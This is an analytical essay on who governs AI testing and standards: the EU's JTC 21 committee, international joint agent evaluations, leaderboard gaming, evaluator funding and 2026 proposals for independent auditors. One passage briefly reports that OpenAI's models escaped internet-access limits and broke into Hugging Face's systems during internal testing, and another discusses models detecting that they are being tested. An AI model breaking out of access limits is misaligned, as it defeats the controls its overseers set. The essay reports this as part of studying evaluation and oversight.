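The EU relies on private standards bodies to write the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Commission requests standards and reviews the results. If it cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Most providers of high-risk systems can also assess their own compliance, so a weak standard could give legal protection to a badly tested product.

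CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
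| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent. The campaigners saw no reason to suspect bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants have more reason than most to list theirs, because they sell their expertise. The Commission put the total number of experts at more than 200, so the search missed at least a quarter of them.

The European Commission's account has changed. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a survey begun in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

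Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independents, the campaigners' sample would have been 62 percent non-industry. The membership may also have changed, or company employees may have been less likely to answer the survey. Outsiders cannot tell, because the survey results are on an internal platform. Even a full list of names would not settle the question, because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

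Experts draft the text in working groups, but national standards bodies vote on it, so counting experts also doesn't show how the committee decides. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One unnamed expert told the campaigners that people from seven countries made very similar points and all had "the same line manager". Sources also said that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed at home, which limits this influence, but leaders also help form that position.

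The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses respectively. They cannot vote on the standards, but they can lead parts of the work. The small-business body chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' body leads a group on inclusiveness. The four receive about 4.2 million euros a year from the EU for their work on all subjects, including AI. Most other participants pay their own costs, which is easier for a multinational than for a charity.

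### A definition of risk, and what the standard covers

The first dispute over content concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An expert on both committees told the campaigners that large American technology companies had pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited both the international text and JTC 21's work on the subject. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert said the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

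The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 developed a separate one. Philip Morris's preferred route for cigarette tests was similar, with an industry body doing the technical work and ISO then endorsing it. In the AI case, a public authority could refuse to give the text legal effect and had enough expertise to see why it should. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. About a dozen Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found faults, including with the technical requirements' level of detail. The Commission also decided to assess the AI standards itself. It had used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, but EY takes part in JTC 21.

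CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the replacement as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. The standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. The Commission's citation made it applicable from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

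Good procedures make good products more likely, but they don't measure the product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, pointed out that a company can complete every required step for reducing bias and still sell a biased system. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that a focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce. The FTC's contractor had a similar problem when he confirmed that the smoking machine was working properly. Under the Commission's checklist, any tests included in a standard should be appropriate and reproducible, which will matter more for forthcoming standards on subjects such as risk management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development.

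The work has been slow. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed it by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though they offered no proof. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on delayed standards that did well at the public comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under this temporary measure, comments would be addressed in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious fault that a critic had already correctly identified.

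The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late preparation of the standards among the reasons for amending the AI Act. The amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Whatever caused the delay, it gave companies more time before the obligations applied. Anyone who prefers no rule has less reason to hurry when the rule depends on a committee reaching consensus.

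### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that until then there is no overriding public interest in releasing the drafts or minutes, and that doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC, which make money by selling standards. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, arguing that they would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of those companies' expertise.

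The last point is sound, but a committee could keep its company experts and still disclose who employs them. The argument about legal status is weaker, because under it the public could see a text once it is binding but never learn who argued for a particular clause or what the committee rejected.

The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless they have consent. The campaigners overstated this rule by quoting only part of the sentence. But another rule keeps working documents within the cooperating bodies, so the minutes are not public.

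Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed their work meaningfully. She still encouraged it to press them for more openness and made several suggestions, which the Commission can decline.

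### Joint tests by government institutes

Britain, Japan and South Korea also have industry groups attached to their AI institutes or assurance policies. Too little is public about these groups to tell who sets their agendas or whether anyone has used their work. The institutes' joint tests are better documented.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its second joint exercise studied how to evaluate language models in different languages. The third, reported in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Britain, Japan and Singapore led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).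 UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries. Britain's institute also tests individual frontier models, but the joint testing was meant to align methods.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) report that automated and human graders may reach inconsistent verdicts on an agent's work because they interpret the task and its context differently. If an agent asked to brief a colleague included a customer's phone number, one grader might call that a leak, while another might think the colleague needed it.

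Such differences can change the result even if every laboratory tests the same agent on the same tasks. Suppose the agent really leaks data in a share p of tasks, and the grader catches a share s of the leaks and wrongly reports a leak in a share f of the other tasks. The measured rate, m, is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If p is 20 percent, a laboratory whose grader has s = 80 percent and f = 10 percent will report 24 percent. Another, with s = 95 percent and f = 20 percent, will report 35 percent. Readers might conclude that the agent behaved worse in the second country, when only the grading differed. Laboratories can correct for this if they know s and f, because

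p = (m − f) / (s − f)

which gives 20 percent in both cases. But to estimate s and f they need a set of tasks with agreed answers, and human graders may disagree about those too. The microarray laboratories could at least check their measurements against known mixtures of RNA. Nobody has an equivalent for whether a disclosure was appropriate.

Singapore and South Korea ran a further test in 2026 to study the problem. They looked at whether agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them, and tried to make the tasks, tools and settings more realistic. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* says that both institutes learned about the method and about running joint tests. Finding out why two honest laboratories disagree is useful progress in a field with few shared reference materials.

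Industry took a more direct part in the network's work in December 2025, when CAISI, the American centre, hosted network members, company representatives and other technical organisations in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. In February 2026 the network published a list of recommended practices and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that this preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, such as its draft guidance on automated benchmarks.

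That may only mean the draft was sensible. But the host also describes its participation as a way to advance American interests and values, and does not name the companies that attended in its announcement. Agreement among ten public bodies would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see what each proposed beforehand and what it gave up.

### How much companies decide

| | Singapore's pilot | EU code | JTC 21 | International network |
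|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | IMDA and its foundation | European Commission | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Member governments |
| Members | 17 companies using AI, 16 testing firms | More than 1,000 stakeholders | More than 200 experts | Ten public bodies |
| Funding | Public agency's subsidiary, with some members' fees | Commission paid for support | Mostly participants, with some EU grants | Presumably member governments |
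| Who decides | Foundation and IMDA write the guidance | Independent chairs wrote the text | National bodies vote, and the Commission grants legal effect | Government institutes |
| Published | Report and 17 case studies | Voluntary code | Standards, but no minutes or member list | Test reports and a list of practices |
| Known use | Voluntary starter kit | Guide to complying with the AI Act | Presumption of compliance with part of the Act | Follow-up test by two members |

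The four groups differ most in how much companies can decide. The network consults companies, while JTC 21 gives them the most control, since their employees can write drafts and help decide how a country votes. JTC 21 is also the only one of the four whose text can give a company a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission's power to refuse a standard is the main protection against companies misusing their control.

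None of the four has yet shown that systems cause less harm in use when they do well on its tests or their makers follow its rules. Singapore could look for evidence by following the 17 applications and comparing the faults testers found with the failures customers later reported. European regulators will be able to compare serious incidents at companies that follow EN 18286 with those at companies that don't, once there are enough of both.

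## Which governance features went with success, and whether they carry over to AI

Nine of the arrangements have run long enough to judge. Seven produced results that held up at least in part, and two, the cigarette test and Dual EC, misled people who relied on them. The six AI groups are too new to judge, so the last column lists only what they have released.

| Case | Who chooses what is measured? | Who holds and runs the test? | Who can delay publication? | Who pays? | Who outside checks the result? | What became of the results |
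|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Member companies | SEMATECH staff, many on loan from members | Members, who got the technology first | Members and the Defense Department | Auditors of money and management | Members kept paying after the subsidy ended |
| Health Effects Institute | Its Research Committee, after hearing sponsors | Outside scientists | Its Review Committee | EPA and industry | Peer reviewers, auditors, anyone who can get the data | Main findings held up, and it published a correction |
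| MAQC | FDA-led project that included array makers | Many laboratories, using shared samples | Three federal agencies | FDA and members | Anyone | Measurements held up, but the ranking method stayed in dispute |
| Genome in a Bottle | NIST and its consortium | Teams ran programs, organisers held new answers | Teams could leave the paper, but not hide entries | NIST, FDA and teams | Anyone | Wide use, with harder versions over time |
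| TREC | A committee, from participants' proposals | Participants ran systems, NIST judged | NIST | Public agencies | Anyone, after release | Decades of research use |
| Face recognition tests | NIST | NIST | NIST and its superiors | Public agencies | Nobody can recheck the photographs | Exposed unequal error rates |
| Cigarette test | FTC | FTC, later an industry laboratory | Companies withheld their own research | Taxpayers, later industry | A contractor, competitors, researchers | Repeatable but misleading |
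| Dual EC | NSA, through X9 and NIST | Laboratories checked products against the standard | NSA could review drafts | Public agencies | Cryptographers, whose warnings did not bind NIST | Probable back door |
| Encryption competitions | NIST sets criteria, anyone picks attacks | Anyone | Whoever finds an attack | NIST and outside researchers | Anyone | AES stands, and attacks broke SIKE and HAWK |
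| US AI consortium | NIST, under government priorities | No public test | NIST, with no deadline | NIST and members | Nobody, without results | No published results from members |
| US frontier model tests | The administration and security agencies | Government staff | The government | Taxpayers | Anyone for open-weight models only | Reports on Chinese models, few on American ones |
| Singapore's pilot | Testers and clients, under the foundation's rules | Outside testing firms | No public rule | A public agency's subsidiary | No public rule | Case studies and voluntary guidelines |
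| EU code | Independent chairs, after consultation | Mostly developers | No public rule | European Commission | EU regulators | Too early |
| JTC 21 | National bodies, with company experts drafting | Mostly the provider | Any large bloc of members, by withholding consensus | Mostly participants | European Commission | First standard took effect in October 2026 |
| International network | Government institutes | The same institutes | Their governments | Presumably their governments | Other members, through repeat tests | Found that graders disagree |

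### Features of the successes, and the exceptions

In most of the successes, outsiders could find a mistake and demonstrate it. Critics reanalysed the microarray data, rescored the genome entries and attacked the candidate ciphers. But outsiders also found the faults in the cigarette test and in Dual EC, years before the agencies dropped them. In both failures the burden of proof was on the critics, whereas HAWK's designers had to defend their own scheme. Outside checking therefore seems to work best when the burden of proof is on whoever wants to keep the measurement.

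Face recognition is an exception, because NIST's figures seem reliable even though nobody outside government can recheck them. NIST had little to gain from making any particular developer look good.

Public control of a test didn't guarantee a good result, since the FTC chose and ran the cigarette test and the result was still poor. Public control wasn't always necessary either, since companies played a large part in SEMATECH and MAQC, and both produced useful results.

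The source of funding explains even less about which efforts succeeded. Industry paid about half the costs of the Health Effects Institute, which still published findings that carmakers disliked, while both failures began with public money. How much control funders had mattered more. Carmakers couldn't choose the institute's reviewers or hold back its reports.

In both failures, an interested party knew, or very probably knew, something about the measurement's weakness and withheld it. Cigarette companies had research on how smokers compensate, and the NSA knew how it had generated its constants. It is harder to say that nobody withheld such knowledge in the successes, because a secret that never came out would have left no trace.

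These patterns are weak evidence, because none of them matches the failures perfectly and even a perfect match could arise by chance. Suppose that exactly two of the nine finished cases lack some feature. There are 36 ways to pick two cases out of nine, so by chance alone those two will be the two failures once in 36 times. Someone who tries five such features, unrelated to one another, will find at least one perfect match about 13 percent of the time.

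The cases are also well documented because they are famous. A consortium that met for three years and produced nothing rarely has its history written, so ordinary failures are missing from the sample. There is no control group either, so nobody knows how good microarray testing would have become if the FDA had left it to the manufacturers.

### Three studies with larger samples

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied nearly all the joint research projects between companies that the Japanese government supported from 1980 to 1992, about 145 of which had usable data on individual firms. They matched each project's goals to patent classes and counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project. Strong research firms are more likely to join such projects, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate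 the projects' effect. Branstetter and Sakakibara therefore controlled for research spending and earlier patenting and, where they could, compared members with similar non-members.

Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another. They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets, though that result was statistically weaker. They also seemed most effective at basic research, but only 53 consortia had ratings of how basic their research was.

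The theory behind the study explains why rivalry might hurt. Suppose four firms each spend 10 on research, and each can use all of its own research plus half of everyone else's. Each firm then has the use of 10 + 0.5 × 30, or 25. But if the four sell competing products, their costs fall together, prices follow, and customers receive much of the gain, which gives each firm less reason to spend the 10.

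Judging by the Japanese results, a consortium of frontier AI developers would benefit from how much its members can learn from one another but suffer from their direct competition. The results also favour joint work on basic questions, such as how to estimate a test's uncertainty, over joint work close to the product. They are based on patents, which measure invention, so they don't show whether a consortium would be honest about its members' products.

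Rivalry can also slow a committee down. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the American Economic Review in 2012) examined the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force works by consensus, so a determined participant can delay a proposal. In Simcoe's model, delay becomes excessive only if each member gains privately when its own technology wins and the winner can't compensate the losers cheaply.

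Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of a committee's participants who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Committees might have slowed down between 1993 and 2003 for other reasons, such as their growing size, so he compared standards with documents that the task force publishes but doesn't endorse as standards. These documents go through the same process but give companies less to fight over.

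Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an added 234 days, or about eight months. Submissions from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Some delay is worthwhile because a technology may improve while the committee debates, but an AI test delayed by eight months may come too late for several models.

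The best evidence on how funding affects findings comes from medicine. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Differences in trial quality, as measured by the usual checks, didn't explain the gap. A sponsor can get a better result from a well-run trial by, for example, comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

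The record of the Health Effects Institute seems to conflict with this, but carmakers that fund the institute don't design its studies or help write them up, as drug companies often do with the trials they pay for. The review can't prove that the institute's rules make the difference, but it does mean that a company-funded AI test without such rules deserves suspicion, even if nobody can find a fault in its statistics.

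### Direct evidence from AI

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It began as an academic project in 2023, and AI companies soon advertised their rankings on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

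Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. If N equal versions each get a score with a standard error of σ, the expected value of the highest score is

true score + c × σ

where c depends on N. It is 0 for one version, about 1.5 for 10 and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, a company that tried 27 identical versions could expect to publish a score 20 points too high. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of votes, which is a small advantage but can be enough to change places among close rivals. Real versions differ, so part of the gain from private testing comes from finding a model that people do prefer. The published score doesn't separate the two.

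Private testing also gave companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4 and 19.2 percent of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. There is no evidence that it improved as much on other tasks.

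Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes with the firms they criticised and had complained that its own model appeared in too few contests. They disclosed this, and much of their data is public. They are fairly generous to the organisers, suggesting that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large providers. This is a useful warning for any public body that depends on a few companies' cooperation. They mainly recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

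OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch disclosed the funding only after OpenAI announced in December that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of its role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for openness.

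Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding some solutions as a check. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but the model, computing power and problem set all differed from those in OpenAI's test. Even without any cheating, the arrangement did damage, because readers in December could not tell how much of the score to believe. A sealed set of problems and disclosure on the first day would have burdened OpenAI very little.

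Even a sound evaluation may not lead to any change. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined what happened after outsiders reported problems with frontier models. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. Casper's team classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of those 211, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.

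Casper's team found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. The 86 percent is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, since a company may fix a fault quietly to avoid drawing attention to it. The team also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. Even so, a customer who read one of these reports usually had no public way to learn whether the developer had fixed the problem.

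### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI models change much faster than cigarettes or human DNA. If a developer releases a new version every three months and a test takes five, the report will describe a model the developer has already replaced. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. They want checks to continue after release, using information on incidents and real use.

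A test method can stay useful even as AI models change quickly. NIST has used the same kind of face recognition test on successive generations of software, and the cholesterol standard has outlasted several kinds of laboratory equipment. A company's safety procedures also change less often than its models, so auditors can study the procedures, though good procedures don't guarantee a safe product. The pace of change is a good reason to avoid committees that need consensus on every test, but it doesn't justify going without tests.

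Access is a more serious difference. Anyone could buy a packet of cigarettes and test it, but evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators could see and giving them very little time. Evaluators who expect to need access again may also soften their reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, however, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts", which leaves developers to decide what is appropriate.

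One response is to put evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes assessments in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluation group METR did the first one in March 2026. This access can reveal risks that a test from outside would miss. During internal testing, for instance, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into that incident used AI credits that OpenAI had paid for, reportedly $400,000 worth. The payment shows how much the evaluator depends on the company, though it doesn't show that METR was lenient, and such an inquiry can hardly avoid using the developer's models.

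A law could require access. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a neutral arbitrator for disputes and would let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. The reporting rule is a good one because if a company withheld information, its published assessment would show a gap instead of a pass.

Disagreement over what to measure is a bigger problem for AI evaluation than it was for genomics. Scientists can test whether a person's DNA contains a variant, but experts disagree about what would count as dangerous biological knowledge. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argues that developers published strong results on biological and hacking tests and then called the models safe, usually without explaining why. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build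 evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

The cigarette test shows that this problem is old and harmful. Testers can reduce it by measuring something closer to the harm, such as whether people finish a task, and by stating in advance what result would be reassuring. They can't remove it, because someone still has to choose the task. It is better to argue openly about that choice than to report a precise score on a test that nobody has defended.

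Openness helped in most of the successes, but it carries over to AI only in part because publishing a test can spoil it, as the Arena experiment illustrates. Testers can release the method and results first, and the questions once they have replaced them. Until then, they need an auditor who can see everything, as Krewski's team could with the pollution data.

Finally, the EPA had to set pollution limits and the FDA had to review drugs, so each needed the research its consortium produced. Most American AI tests have no agency that needs their results in this way. Belfer Center researchers suggest formal duties to respond, fix and follow up, like those in the food, drug and aviation industries. Without a regulator, buyers and insurers can still use test results, and publicity can put some pressure on companies. But a company's rivals and customers can react only to results they are allowed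 to read, so secret results have much less effect than they would if they went to an agency with the power to act.

### A worked design: does a model help novices in the laboratory?

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help untrained people do potentially dangerous biological work. Testers can't ethically use that work in the test, so they choose a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. They recruit 600 novices and randomly assign 200 to each of three groups. All three groups may search the internet; the second may also use the model, and the third may also ask a human tutor. Judges watch recordings of the finished work without knowing which group each person was in.

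The tutored group is a control. If people with an expert beside them do no better than people with a search engine, the trial can't detect help, and a reassuring result for the model would be uninformative. MAQC's second phase used the patient's sex for a similar purpose.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with help. It gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional level of significance. If 10 percent of people succeed alone and 20 percent succeed with the model, n is 196. If the model raises success to 30 percent, 59 people per group are enough.

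The table divides the work so that the developer supplies what only it can supply and decides as little as possible.

| Task | Who does it | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the protocol | Biologists, statisticians and security experts whom a public measurement agency appoints | Comment in writing, on the public record |
| Hold the tasks and scoring rules | The agency | See them after the agency has retired them |
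| Run the trial | A university laboratory that the agency picks | Supply the model and certify its version |
| Pay | All large developers, through compulsory fees paid in advance, with public money for the control groups | Neither choose the laboratory nor get a refund |
| Check the result | A second laboratory that repeats part of the trial, and auditors who rescore the recordings | Dispute a score, with reasons |
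| Publish | The agency, within 60 days of the last session | Ask within 30 days for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, with the agency deciding |

Each row addresses a problem in the record. Compulsory fees prevent a developer from withdrawing its money after a bad result. Public comments let the developer warn that a task is unrealistic without the private meetings that caused trouble when the EU code was drafted. The publication deadline is included because the US consortium's agreement has none. The protocol should also require the developer to hand over its own research on the test's weaknesses, which cigarette companies never had to do.

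The agency must decide before the trial who bears the burden of proof. Suppose 10 percent of the internet group succeed and 16 percent of the group with the model do. The difference is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −1 to 13 points. This model would pass under a rule that restricts a model only after testers prove that it helps, but it would fail under a rule that requires evidence that the effect is below 10 points. The stricter rule resembles an encryption competition, but a harmless model may fail because the trial was too small, so whoever adopts the rule has to pay for large trials.

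Somebody must then use the result. The agency could send it to a named official, who would have 30 days to act or explain publicly why no action is needed. This would ensure that every finding gets a response, though not necessarily a good decision.

The design is as slow as other uplift trials. The agency could also run a quick automated test on the same model and learn over several trials whether its score predicts how much the model actually helps people. A handful of trials would support only a rough prediction. Students paid to take part may also try less hard than a determined attacker. And because the procedure is harmless, it would not trigger the model's safeguards, so the trial would measure only what the model can teach, and the agency would need a separate test of whether the safeguards work.

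One advantage of human participants is that the model would probably be less likely to detect the trial than an automated test, because the questions come from real people working on a real task. The developer might detect the trial more easily than the model if all the questions reach its servers from one laboratory. Running the model on neutral computers would solve this, if the model's owner agrees.

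### The 2026 proposals

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the closest match to this design. The clearinghouse, a new federal body, would accredit private auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could no longer pick a friendly one. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, as Amazon did with face recognition. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so its independence might be weakened too.

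Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. They point to credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis collected fees from the banks whose securities they rated. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under their scheme, one body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund would collect the fees, then choose and pay the evaluator. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell advice to companies they assess, a rule borrowed from American law on financial auditors.

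The proposal's publication rules are more cautious than the worked design's. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the scope, overall result and limits, plus anonymous trends across many evaluations. That protects trade secrets but gives outside scientists little to recheck. The proposal comes from leaders of evaluation organisations, which could receive money from such a fund. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the proposed separation would restrain evaluators as well as developers.

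Several states have passed laws on independent AI evaluation, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. California will let evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a lenient evaluation could help a company in court against someone its product had harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require assessments every six months by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses.

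The White House chose a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company is to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" and have a committee of its board review the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open whether these steps will become law. For now, each company appears to choose its own auditor, and the report goes to the company's own directors.

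Anthropic had already arranged, at its own expense, for the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. That statement fairly describes the problem with Anthropic's own arrangement. A developer can't set up a common fund alone, but it could accept an evaluator that somebody else had chosen.

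More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer, and to refuse any payment that depends on the findings. They also want each company to host several evaluation organisations, which would be free to say where they disagree. These conditions deal well with corrupt payments, but less well with an evaluator who writes an honest but gentle report in the hope of a second contract. Having a neutral party assign evaluators removes that incentive.

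Government could also do the testing itself. A plan for an enlarged CAISI, summarised in IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimates that it would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Such a centre could keep its own secret tests and, like NIST's face recognition team, would have no obligation to a client. Senior officials who want American models to look good could still put pressure on it, so the plan would need a publication rule strong enough to withstand them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists funding and guaranteed access among the questions that proposals for a new American body have left open.
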